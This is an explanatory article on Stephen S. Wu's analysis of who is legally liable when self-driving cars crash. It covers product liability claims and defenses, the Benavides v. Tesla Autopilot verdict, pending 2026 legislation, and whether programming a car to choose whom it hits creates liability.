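# Stephen S. Wu on Liability for Self-Driving Car Crashes

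## Who can be held responsible when a self-driving car crashes

Liability law for self-driving cars determines who pays when one injures someone. In the United States it is mostly state law, most of which courts developed for human drivers and ordinary defective products. Stephen S. Wu, a technology lawyer at Silicon Valley Law Group in San Jose, California, has written and spoken since at least 2013 about how liability law applies to robots and self-driving cars. Wu chaired the American Bar Association's Section of Science and Technology Law in 2010–2011. According to the biography in Business Law Today, Wu also wrote chapters for the association's books in 2019, on product liability for AI and robots and on legal issues with connected vehicles. Most of Wu's work on crashes, which runs to 2020, covers what a manufacturer can expect in court and what it can do beforehand to improve the outcome.

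A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. Negligence, the usual tort in road accidents, is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. Under product liability, makers and sellers are liable for injuries caused by defects in their products. Some product claims are based on negligence, but many are based on strict liability, under which the maker or seller is liable whether or not anyone was careless.

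Responsibility also depends a lot on whether a human was supposed to be watching the road. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes, but a human must keep watching the road. In a self-driving car (Wu's term is "autonomous vehicle", or AV), the system does all the driving while it is on, and no human supervises it. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5. Driver assistance goes up to Level 2, and self-driving starts at Level 3, where the person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car needs nobody in that seat as long as it stays within set places and conditions.

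### Wu's list of defendants

In August 2016 Wu moderated a program at the American Bar Association's annual meeting, "Driverless Cars in the Fast Lane: Liability Ahead", and spoke there on product liability. The ABA Journal's *Who gets the blame when driverless cars crash?* gives the outline. Wu began with a fatal crash in Florida that May, in which the driver of a Tesla had been using Autopilot, and asked who was responsible. In a conventional crash it could be the driver, the automaker, the maker of a part, or perhaps a local government that had not maintained the road. For an autonomous vehicle Wu added software developers, hackers, security providers, data storage providers "and more". (The article puts Autopilot at "level three". It is a Level 2 system, and the difference matters, because at Level 2 the driver has no business looking away.)

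Among the new names on the list, a software developer is a parts maker whose part is code, and it will often be the automaker itself. A hacker who causes a crash is plainly liable, but that does little to help the injured person if nobody can find the hacker. Security and storage companies are listed because someone will claim that they let the hacker in or lost data the car needed. The list names parties a lawyer might sue, a much larger group than those likely to lose.

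In *Who is responsible when a driverless car gets into an accident?*, a May 2016 interview for the San Francisco radio station KALW, Wu told Johnston that self-driving cars would put "a lot of responsibility in the hands of the manufacturers". Wu's point was that manufacturers need people on staff who think about ethics, so the remark is thin evidence for a view about legal liability. Still, it fits the rest of Wu's work, which mostly treats the manufacturer as the main defendant.

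### One crash in three kinds of car

Suppose a car has broken down at night in a traffic lane. Another car comes up behind it, does not brake, and injures the person inside.

If the approaching car is ordinary, the injured person sues its driver for negligence, and in practice the driver's insurer handles the claim. The automaker can be liable only if something in the car failed, such as the brakes. The injured person may be partly at fault for stopping in a bad place, in which case most states reduce the award.

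With driver assistance switched on, the driver still had a duty to watch, so the negligence claim against the driver stands, but the manufacturer can now face a claim as well. *Hudson v. Tesla*, a 2018 Florida suit, arose from almost exactly this crash, except that the Tesla's own driver sued. Wyatt (2019), in *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless Vehicles*, describes the complaint. Autopilot had failed to identify a car left on the highway, and the Tesla hit it at full speed. The driver alleged that the system, or its marketing, misled drivers into thinking they could rely on it with little input. The driver also sued the owner of the parked car for leaving it there. In a Utah case from the same year, *Lommatzsch v. Tesla*, the driver sued both Tesla and a service center that had replaced one of the car's sensors.

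The manufacturer's reply is that the driver should have been looking. Laura Ruettgers, an insurance lawyer who spoke at the 2016 program, said the injured side in the Florida crash could blame Tesla or the outside company whose technology Autopilot used, and Tesla could blame the driver, who by some accounts had been watching a movie. She expected such disputes to be common as long as drivers kept some of the responsibility. According to Wyatt, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, attributed that crash to the driver, who had about seven seconds to avoid it. Juries can also divide the blame, as one in Florida did in 2025 when it held Tesla partly responsible in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

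If the approaching car is a Level 4 robotaxi, its passenger is no more responsible for the crash than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, so the claim that came first in the other two versions is no longer available. In *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a 2026 advisory, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says an injured person may instead allege that an algorithm predicted badly, a sensor was faulty, or a defendant failed to disclose the conditions that the system cannot handle. The possible defendants are the vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of the driving system and the remote operator (the company or person who assists the car from a distance).

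The car fails to brake in all three versions, but the third raises the question of whether its software is flawed. Unlike one driver's lapse, a flaw in driving software is probably present in every car that runs the same version. For example, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A proven defect gives the injured person a strong claim against a company that can pay, but proving one takes engineers and the company's own records, while a claim against a human driver might need only a witness who saw the driver looking at a phone.

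A robotaxi operator can still be negligent if it neglects its sensors, trains its remote staff badly or sends cars out in weather beyond the system's limits. Private owners may also be liable, and Wyatt gives the example of an owner who does not install the manufacturer's security patches. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may ignore a request to take over, or the request may come too late to act on. Greenberg Traurig expects both manufacturers and drivers to face claims over such handoffs, and reports that some automakers have retreated from Level 3 because of the risk. Where one company develops the driving system and also runs the fleet, as Waymo does, it is the defendant for both defect and negligence claims, so it matters less which claim succeeds.

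### How much of the cost moves to the industry

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who also spoke at the 2016 program, mostly rejected the worry that manufacturers would be ruined if claims moved to them from drivers. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), Smith argues that the industry will end up with "a bigger slice of a smaller pie". Crashes were then killing roughly 35,000 people on US roads each year and injuring nearly four million. Smith argues that automated systems are likely to be substantially safer than human drivers, so the total cost of crashes should fall. More of the remaining crashes will involve product liability, because the system and its designers will have made the driving decisions.

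That phrase is consistent with the industry paying either more or less than it does now. The industry's bill is its share of crash costs multiplied by the total. To use invented numbers, if crashes cost 100 today and the industry pays 5, and automation cuts the total to 40 of which the industry pays 20, then society is 60 better off but the industry's bill has quadrupled. The bill falls only if the total shrinks by a larger factor than the share grows. Smith concludes that the costs will be large but "not extraordinarily so", and that existing product liability law is probably compatible with automated driving.

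Smith acknowledges that the estimates are good to an order of magnitude at best, and that many of them assume every vehicle on every trip is automated, which Smith calls "pure fantasy". The years when automated and human-driven cars share the road are the hard case, and Smith expects crashes between the two to raise distinct product liability questions.

The more durable part of the argument, in my reading of the evidence since, is about prices.

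A manufacturer that expects to pay for crashes will add the cost to the price of the car. The buyer of a conventional car pays for crashes through insurance premiums instead, but states require so little coverage that victims bear some of the cost. The safer self-driving car can then look more expensive and sell slowly, leaving people in more dangerous cars. Uncertainty has a similar effect, since a company that cannot predict its liability will delay sales or set prices to cover the worst case. Smith suggested selling rides instead of cars, so that the company recovers its costs gradually and can adjust as it learns. Waymo's paid rides now follow that model.

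Wyatt, a partner at the law firm Skadden, thinks it too simple to suppose, as many commentators did, that nearly all liability will fall on manufacturers. Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and Google had said by 2015 that they would accept liability for crashes that their self-driving technology caused. But the law does not require any product to be perfectly safe, and even the fastest computer may be unable to stop for a pedestrian who steps out a split second before the car arrives. Other people will also continue to cause crashes. Processors, sensors, maps and software come from many suppliers, and it may be hard to tell whose part failed. Road authorities may be at fault too. After one driver died in a collision with a highway crash barrier, the resulting suit named both the manufacturer and the State of California. If a car is hacked, liability could extend to the hacker, a cloud provider and an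 owner who skipped an update.

This reads like Wu's 2016 list with reasons added, and it is sound as a list of possible defendants. It is weaker as a prediction about self-driving cars, because three of the four lawsuits that Wyatt cites against makers of automated driving technology concerned Tesla's driver assistance, which a human was supposed to supervise. Only *Nilsson v. General Motors* involved a self-driving car. A motorcyclist brought that case over a sudden lane change, and GM settled it in 2018. The point about suppliers also helps manufacturers less than it seems to. In most states, the company that sells a finished car is liable for a defective part in it, whoever made the part, so the injured person can sue the automaker and leave the companies to divide the cost. Wyatt also wondered whether software counts as a "product". Greenberg Traurig reports that by 2026 courts were increasingly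 treating the automated driving system as the product, just like brakes or airbags.

### What statutes and federal policy settle

Very little of this comes from legislation. California's Vehicle Code section 38750, enacted in 2012, defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who causes the technology to engage. That works well enough for an owner who switches the system on at home. With a robotaxi, it is arguable whether the operator is the company that dispatches the car or the rider who starts the trip. Being the operator also does not by itself make someone liable for a crash.

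In September 2016, the federal Department of Transportation published guidelines asking states to allocate tort liability among owners, operators, passengers, manufacturers and others. Xu (2017) points out in *Liability of Tesla’s Autopilot System Under California Tort Law* that the department gave states very little guidance on how to do so.

Earlier that year, NHTSA had said that the computer in Google's car could count as its "driver" under federal safety standards, which refer to a driver when they specify how to build a car. The agency did not decide who pays for a crash. KALW's introduction to the Wu interview therefore had no basis in NHTSA's interpretation for concluding that the computer, and not the human, would be at fault.

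Of Wu's 2016 remarks, the ABA Journal reported none on statutes or federal policy, and KALW printed only the one about manufacturers. Smith discussed laws and policy at the program and thought that the few states that already had laws had acted too soon.

Ten years on, Congress still has not passed a liability statute for self-driving cars, so each state's old tort rules apply by default. The states have done more on traffic enforcement. According to the car site Wheelfront, police in California had read the word "driver" in the traffic code literally and so wrote no tickets when nobody was at the wheel. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must send the notice to the department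 within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as a danger to others. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

Wheelfront adds that the notice carries no fine and does not establish that the company owes anyone money. It may still matter in court, because an injured person's lawyer would want its dated record of what the car did. The broader rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) will produce more such records. Manufacturers must report system failures and hard braking, and must prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The department can also limit a fleet's size, speed or territory. Texas has a new law too, which ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles in Texas*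 (2026) covered after a Waymo car in Houston had tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way.

The main federal proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which a House subcommittee approved by 12 votes to 11 in February. It would require a safety case for every automated driving system at Level 3 or above and would stop states from banning vehicles that have one. It would not block lawsuits. Under the committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), meeting the new requirements "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made rules that include most of tort law. States would also keep their traffic and insurance laws.

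A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, has advanced further, but its rules for automated vehicles apply only to commercial ones such as trucks and buses. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, report a committee vote of 62 to 2 in May; despite their title, the full House had not voted. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reported that the committee's likely next chair did not intend to start from scratch.

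NHTSA is drafting standards for how self-driving cars must behave on the road. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July that the aim was for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The plans do not cover who pays after a crash.

The U.S. Senate's *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Fischer and Lummis introduced on August 6, would prohibit common-law liability for failing to build or equip a vehicle beyond what federal safety standards require. Four House members introduced a bill of the same name that day. For self-driving cars, the effect would depend heavily on what counts as an applicable standard, because NHTSA has not finished its standards on driving behavior. If a court found that no standard applied, the manufacturer might get no protection. Once NHTSA issued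 one, it could be very hard to sue over a car that met it. Both bills went to committee, and if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

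## What an injured person must prove, and how a manufacturer can answer

A person injured by a self-driving car can usually bring several claims against its manufacturer at once. Each claim has elements, which are the facts the injured person (the plaintiff) must prove to win. Wu's *Product Liability Issues in the U.S. and Associated Risk Management* (2015) focuses on strict liability, negligence and breach of warranty.

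### The elements of each claim

Wu considers strict liability the easiest to prove. Most states base their version on section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that has no legal force of its own. Under it, the plaintiff must prove that:

- the defendant sold the product,
- the defendant is in the business of selling that kind of product,
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it left the defendant's hands,
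- it reached the user without substantial change, and
- the defect was the proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

In a strict liability claim, it does not matter how careful the defendant was. The plaintiff needs no contract with the defendant and can sue almost any company in the chain from parts maker to dealer. A few states do not recognize strict liability.

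For negligence, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant had a duty to provide a reasonably safe product or to warn of its dangers, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach proximately caused the injury. Negligence is harder to prove because the plaintiff has to show what the company did wrong as well as what was wrong with the car.

A warranty is a promise about a product. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made one, that the product did not meet it at the time of sale, and that the defect proximately caused an injury that resulted in a loss. The promise can be express, as in an advertisement, or implied by law. Wu expected plaintiffs to rely mainly on the implied promise that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose (for example, the head of a new hammer should not fly off). The plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness here either, but sellers can sometimes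 disclaim a warranty, and a plaintiff who fails to notify the seller of the problem may lose.

Buyers can also sue under consumer-protection laws for financial loss, for example if a car is worth less than its advertising implied. However, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that a federal appeals court has undone a class action accusing Tesla of misleading buyers about self-driving.

Section 402A applies less clearly to robotaxis than to cars that people buy, because a company that builds its own robotaxis and sells only rides can argue that it never sold the product. Courts have extended strict liability to companies that lease products, so this argument may well fail, but the plaintiff should probably plead negligence too.

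### When a design is defective

A product can be defective because of a mistake in making one unit, inadequate warnings, or a flawed design. Wu expected claims over design and warnings to matter most for self-driving cars.

Wu lists five tests that courts use to decide whether a product's design is defective. In some states, the jury decides whether a reasonable manufacturer that knew of the danger would still have sold the product. Other states combine tests and may make the manufacturer prove that the design was sound, and still others leave the question to the jury's discretion. Florida courts use the remaining two, consumer expectations and risk-utility. Beth Bloom, the federal judge in *Benavides v. Tesla*, set out both in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which she issued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

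Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. According to Wu, courts typically use this test where consumers can see from the nature of the product how it might injure them. The test works well for brakes that fail but less well for software, because most people don't know how safely a particular algorithm should perform.

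The plaintiff in *Harcourt v. Tesla*, which a California appeals court decided in March 2026, sued under the consumer-expectations test and lost. She had left a Model X parked with its doors open and the key fob inside, and her two-year-old climbed in and drove it into her. Axelrad (2026) reports that the court ruled against her because she had not shown that the design fell below the "minimal safety assumptions" of ordinary consumers.

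Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. In Florida, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and must show that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Showing that a safer design exists is not enough, because a manufacturer has no duty to build the safest car possible.

This comes close to negligence, since a company that passes up a reasonable, safer design has arguably been careless. Strict liability therefore helps the plaintiff less in a design case than Wu's ranking suggests. It mainly spares the plaintiff from proving what the company knew and how it made its decisions.

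The plaintiff will almost always need an expert under either test. Insurance Journal (2026) reported on a driver who blamed a crash on her Tesla's touchscreen but named no expert and offered no evidence of a safer design. The judge ruled for Tesla without a trial.

### Defects peculiar to self-driving cars

Wu first lists defects that any car can have, such as weak metal or faulty wiring, which courts already know how to handle. Self-driving cars can also have new kinds of defects. For example, if the mountings for a car's lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) are weak, the car may suddenly lose its sensor data and crash.

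Wu was more concerned about the driving software. It may rely on sensor data that is too sparse, inaccurate or slow. It may fail to recognize a pedestrian, or recognize one but have a poor method of avoiding the collision. It may handle ordinary turns and merges badly, or change speed unpredictably. A car that a human sometimes drives must alert that person before handing over control and then make the transition safely.

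The 2015 catalog also includes security holes. Wu later warned in *AI Product Liability Issues and Associated Risk Management* that one cyber attack or defect could cause crashes across a whole fleet at once. Another entry in the catalog is a programmer's decision about whom to hit when a crash is unavoidable, which raises separate legal questions.

A plaintiff may have trouble working out which defect to allege. If a car did not stop, the cause could be bad sensor data, failed recognition, poor collision avoidance or a hacked system, and the plaintiff would need different evidence to prove each one.

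### A pedestrian at night

Suppose a self-driving car is traveling at 40 mph on an unlit road when a man in a dark coat walks across. The car hits him without braking. Its records show that the lidar detected something 200 feet away, but that the software classified it as a plastic bag until just before the impact.

Every claim requires proof of causation, so the man needs a crash-reconstruction expert. If the system takes half a second to react and the car then brakes hard, it stops in roughly 105 feet. The car had 200 feet, so correct recognition would have prevented the crash. If he had stepped out from behind a van 40 feet ahead, the car would have hit him anyway, and he could argue only that earlier braking would have made the injury less severe.

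Under the consumer-expectations test, the man's lawyer argues anyone would expect a self-driving car to stop for a person when it had 200 feet in which to notice him. I think many jurors would agree. The man still needs a software expert to show from the car's records that the fault lay in recognition rather than, say, the brakes. The manufacturer will answer that ordinary consumers have no settled expectations about how well lidar and software identify dark coats at night.

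The risk-utility test requires more engineering work. An expert on recognition software has to propose a specific alternative, perhaps software that slows the car for any object it cannot identify. Ideally the expert runs that software on the recorded sensor data and shows that the car would have stopped in time. The manufacturer's expert can then run it on data from thousands of other trips and count how often it brakes hard for a real plastic bag with a truck close behind. If the alternative would cause more crashes than it prevents, the man probably loses on this test. The manufacturer holds most of the data, so the man's lawyer will have to fight for access to it.

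To prove negligence, the injured person must show what a reasonable company would have done differently. Good evidence would be a test report in which the company's engineers recorded poor recognition at night, if the company then launched the car without fixing the problem. An expert on industry practice could explain how other companies test for the same problem.

The pedestrian's warranty claim is weaker because he did not buy the car. According to Wu, most states let buyers and their family members sue a manufacturer they never dealt with, but a pedestrian may not qualify. An owner injured in the same car would have a stronger claim, especially if advertising had promised that the car could detect pedestrians at night. The owner would need an expert to show that the car did not perform as promised.

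A failure-to-warn claim would also be awkward, because pedestrians do not read a car's manual. The man would have to argue, probably with help from an expert on how people respond to warnings, that a better warning would have persuaded the owner not to use the system on dark roads.

### The manufacturer's defenses

The most common defenses concern the plaintiff's own conduct. If a jury values a pedestrian's injuries at $1 million but finds him 30 percent responsible for crossing carelessly, he typically receives $700,000. A manufacturer may also argue that the plaintiff misused or modified the product, or assumed the risk by accepting an obvious danger, as a golfer accepts that a ball might hit him.

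Wu argues that many of these defenses weaken once the car drives itself. A person who is not in control cannot have driven carelessly. Once self-driving cars reach the mass market, a seller also cannot realistically claim that the user accepted the risk of untested technology.

This is right about people inside a car that needs no human driver, but only partly right at Level 3, where the car can hand control back to a human. A manufacturer can also still use these defenses against people outside the car, such as Wu's example of a pedestrian who darts out faster than any human or machine could react. Wu also expected some owners to modify their cars or abuse the sensors for fun, which would give the manufacturer a defense if a crash followed.

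Wu expected the other key defense to be "state of the art", meaning that a safer design was not technologically feasible when the manufacturer sold the product. Only some states accept this defense. Software updates complicate it, because a car sold in 2026 may be running 2029 software when it crashes. A manufacturer that sent out the update will struggle to argue that the jury should judge the design by what was feasible in 2026.

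Preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, can defeat a claim completely, but Wu mentions it only in a footnote. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a suit over a missing airbag because federal rules had deliberately given automakers a choice of restraints. For now the defense is probably weak against claims about how a self-driving car drives, since NHTSA has not finished its standards for driving behavior.

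### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In 2015 Wu had no lawsuits against makers of self-driving cars to learn from. *Benavides* tests much of his account, but that case concerned Autopilot, which only assists the driver.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. McGee pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not warn McGee or apply its emergency brakes. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

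The plaintiffs (Angulo and the representative of Benavides Leon's estate) claimed defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Fortune (2025) reports that Bloom threw out the last two claims before trial. According to the law firm WSHB, the manufacturing claim failed because they had no evidence that the car departed from Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs did not plead breach of warranty or ordinary negligence over the design, which fits Wu's view that strict liability is the easier route.

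The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, where the owner's manual advised against it. They also said that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers watching the road. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains that a driver who ignored Autopilot's warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. Finally, the plaintiffs said that the car should have braked for what it had detected.

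The braking claim fits Wu's list, and the monitoring claim is related to unsafe handover. But Wu did not include a system that people can switch on where it does not work, which may be a serious omission.

Both sides had arguments under the consumer-expectations test. McGee had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle but knew watching the road was the driver's job. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that no ordinary consumer would expect a car to stop while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

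Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiffs could cite an existing alternative, because Cadillac already restricted where its Super Cruise system would work. Tesla replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one had such a restriction, and that model's system was hands-free, unlike Autopilot. Tesla also argued that making cars brake for hazards outside their lane would make them brake for things that were not there.

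Tesla's state-of-the-art defense is much stronger against the braking claim than against the claims about road restrictions and driver monitoring. Tesla says that no car in 2019 could have stopped in those conditions, and that the plaintiffs never named one that could. On the other two claims, Tesla was mostly arguing about what was customary rather than what was feasible. Cadillac had shown that a system could be restricted to certain roads, and by Tesla's own count four cars used a camera to monitor the driver.

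Tesla also argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that it was speculative to say whether McGee would have used the phone without Autopilot. Another of their experts, Alan Moore, testified that Tesla could have prevented the crash by, for example, disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced shutoffs. Bloom let the jury decide, because under Florida law a defect need only be a substantial cause of the injury.

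Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant. In most states, a driver found 67 percent responsible could not have collected anything from Tesla, but these plaintiffs were bystanders and the jury assigned them no fault.

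Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

Much of the money depends on how the court treats the punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which puts the $200 million award well within it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues for using only Tesla's share. It cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that used the net award, which seems to me a good argument for a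 reduction. The brief also argues that the Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages, and that there should be none because a Florida appeals court rejected them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025).

| If the appeals court… | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| upholds the whole judgment | $42.57m | $200.00m | $242.57m |
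| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| limits them to the amount of Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| removes them | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| rejects liability altogether | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the same crash had involved a car with no human driver, Tesla could not have blamed McGee or pointed to a foot on the accelerator. If the jury had assigned McGee's 67 percent of the fault to the manufacturer as well, it would have owed $129 million in compensatory damages alone. But the plaintiffs could not have claimed that the car failed to keep its driver attentive, so they would have had to rely more on its failure to brake, where the state-of-the-art defense was strongest. GM settled *Nilsson v. General Motors*, the earlier suit over a self-driving car, so that case does not show how a jury would weigh these arguments.

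## Liability for programming a car to choose whom it hits

Most lawsuits over a car's design allege that the car failed to do something, such as recognize a pedestrian. But a self-driving car could also kill someone while working as its manufacturer intended. Wu (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles, trolley problems, and the law*, considers a manufacturer that programs its cars to steer away from a large group of people and toward one person because it believes this is the ethical choice. Wu concludes that the manufacturer could be liable to that person.

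The example comes from the moral philosopher Philippa Foot, who in 1967 described a trolley driver whose brakes have failed. The driver can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander next to a switch. According to Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, Thomson concluded that the bystander may throw the switch but does not have to. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes the self-driving version, in which software programmed in advance replaces the bystander. This matters a lot in court because a manufacturer has years to make a decision that a bystander must make in seconds.

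### The family's claim and the risk-utility test

In a concrete version of Wu's case, a self-driving car is going 40 mph when five people run out from behind a bus 80 feet ahead. The car cannot stop in time. Its software estimates that braking in the lane would kill more people than swerving, so the car steers onto the sidewalk. It kills a woman standing there, and her family sues.

Causation is unusually simple for the family to prove, since the woman would have been unhurt if the car had stayed in its lane. She did nothing wrong, so the manufacturer cannot reduce the award by blaming her. The car's records may well show that the software selected her. The family can also propose an obvious alternative design, a car that brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane.

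Wu thinks that product liability law may, in some jurisdictions, let a manufacturer make such a choice without becoming liable, though some risk remains. The risk-utility test could allow this because it includes benefits to the five people in the road. If braking in the lane leaves each of the five with a 10 percent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 0.5. If swerving gives the woman a 40 percent chance of dying, the expected number is 0.4. Swerving is then the safer design, and a jury could find that the car was not defective even though it killed her.

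Swerving is only slightly better than braking, though. If the car has miscounted and only three people are in the road, braking leads to 0.3 expected deaths and is the better choice. False alarms would also weaken the case for the rule, since a car might swerve onto the sidewalk to avoid shadows or steam.

This argument also helps the manufacturer much less if the family can rely on the consumer-expectations test. Few people expect a car to drive onto a sidewalk and hit someone on purpose, even if doing so would reduce the total harm.

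### Necessity

Wu then considers three traditional defenses (necessity, self-defense and sudden emergency) and finds none of them effective.

Necessity excuses some harm done to prevent something worse. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Necessity* distinguishes public necessity, averting a disaster to the community, from private necessity, protecting oneself or particular other people. Public necessity is a complete defense at common law, but someone who acts from private necessity still has to pay for actual damage. The manufacturer would argue that its car killed one person to save several, and would want the court to treat this as public necessity so that it owes nothing.

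The main problem is that both rules concern trespass to land or movable property, as does section 263 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Christie explains that section 263 lets a person use or destroy someone else's movable property to protect life or property, but the person must pay for harm done for his own or a third party's benefit. It provides no privilege to run someone over. Cohan notes that courts have consistently refused the necessity defense for intentional homicide. However, under a commentary on Hawaii's penal code published by the state legislature, necessity could justify taking a life to avoid a far greater loss of life. That might keep someone out of prison, but it does not settle whether the victim's family would receive compensation.

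Even if a court extended private necessity to people, the manufacturer would probably have to pay. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota, the steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, doing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". If the ropes had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the owner would have owed nothing. By the same reasoning, a car that skids onto the sidewalk on unexpected ice is like the drifting ship, while a car that steers there to save other people is like the ship its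 crew held in place.

Christie thinks that scholars have read far too much into *Vincent*, which involved no danger to life. In *Mouse's Case* (1609), a ferry passenger who threw another passenger's goods overboard to save the people on board was not liable for the loss. This line of cases could help a manufacturer whose car swerved into an empty parked truck, but not one whose car hit a person. Christie rejects the idea that a private person may ever intentionally kill an innocent person to save a larger number.

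### Defense of self

People may use reasonable force to protect themselves, and often others, from "wrongful injury or attack", in the words of a jury instruction in the California Court of Appeal case *People v. Haag*. The manufacturer would argue that its car used force to protect the five people or, in other versions of the case, its own passengers.

But the woman on the sidewalk was not attacking anyone, and the danger to the five people came from the car itself. The closest thing to a helpful authority is reasoning quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Mathews* (1979). Under that reasoning, someone who lawfully shoots at an attacker and accidentally hits a bystander has not committed a crime, because the shooter had no criminal intent toward the attacker that could transfer to the bystander. In Wu's scenario there is no attacker, and the car hits the woman because its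 software steered toward her. *Mathews* is also a criminal case, so it would not decide a claim for money.

### Sudden emergency

The law does not expect a driver in an emergency to choose as well as someone who has time to think. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 452. Sudden Emergency* (2025), a standard jury instruction, the defendant must prove that:

- a sudden and unexpected emergency put someone in actual or apparent danger of immediate injury,
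- the defendant did not cause it, and
- the defendant acted as a reasonably careful person would have, even if another course later looks safer.

The facts of *Myhaver v. Knutson* (1997), a Supreme Court of Arizona case, seem to favor a manufacturer. Elmo Knutson was driving in Phoenix when a car pulled out of a shopping center and came toward him in his lane. He accelerated and swerved across a double yellow line. He avoided that car but hit a pickup going the other way, seriously injuring its driver, Bruce Myhaver. The jury found Knutson not liable, and the court upheld the verdict. A manufacturer would argue that its car likewise swerved away from one crash and into another.

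Knutson's swerve was probably a reflex. The car also swerves within a fraction of a second, but it follows a rule that the manufacturer chose months or years earlier, after meetings and simulations. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, which Wu cites, Lin (2016) observes that programmers and manufacturers make these decisions "under no truly urgent time-constraint". The Arizona court also wanted judges to give the instruction only rarely, when the driver could not have been expected to anticipate the events, and a manufacturer that has written a rule for an emergency has anticipated it.

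The defense is also weak because it only helps show reasonable care, which can defeat a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim. As the Supreme Court of Arizona explained, an emergency is only one of the circumstances a jury considers when it decides whether someone took reasonable care.

### The least risky design

Wu concludes that programming a car to avoid collisions as much as possible appears to minimize legal risk under current law. In the bus example, a car programmed this way would brake as hard as it could and swerve only into clear space.

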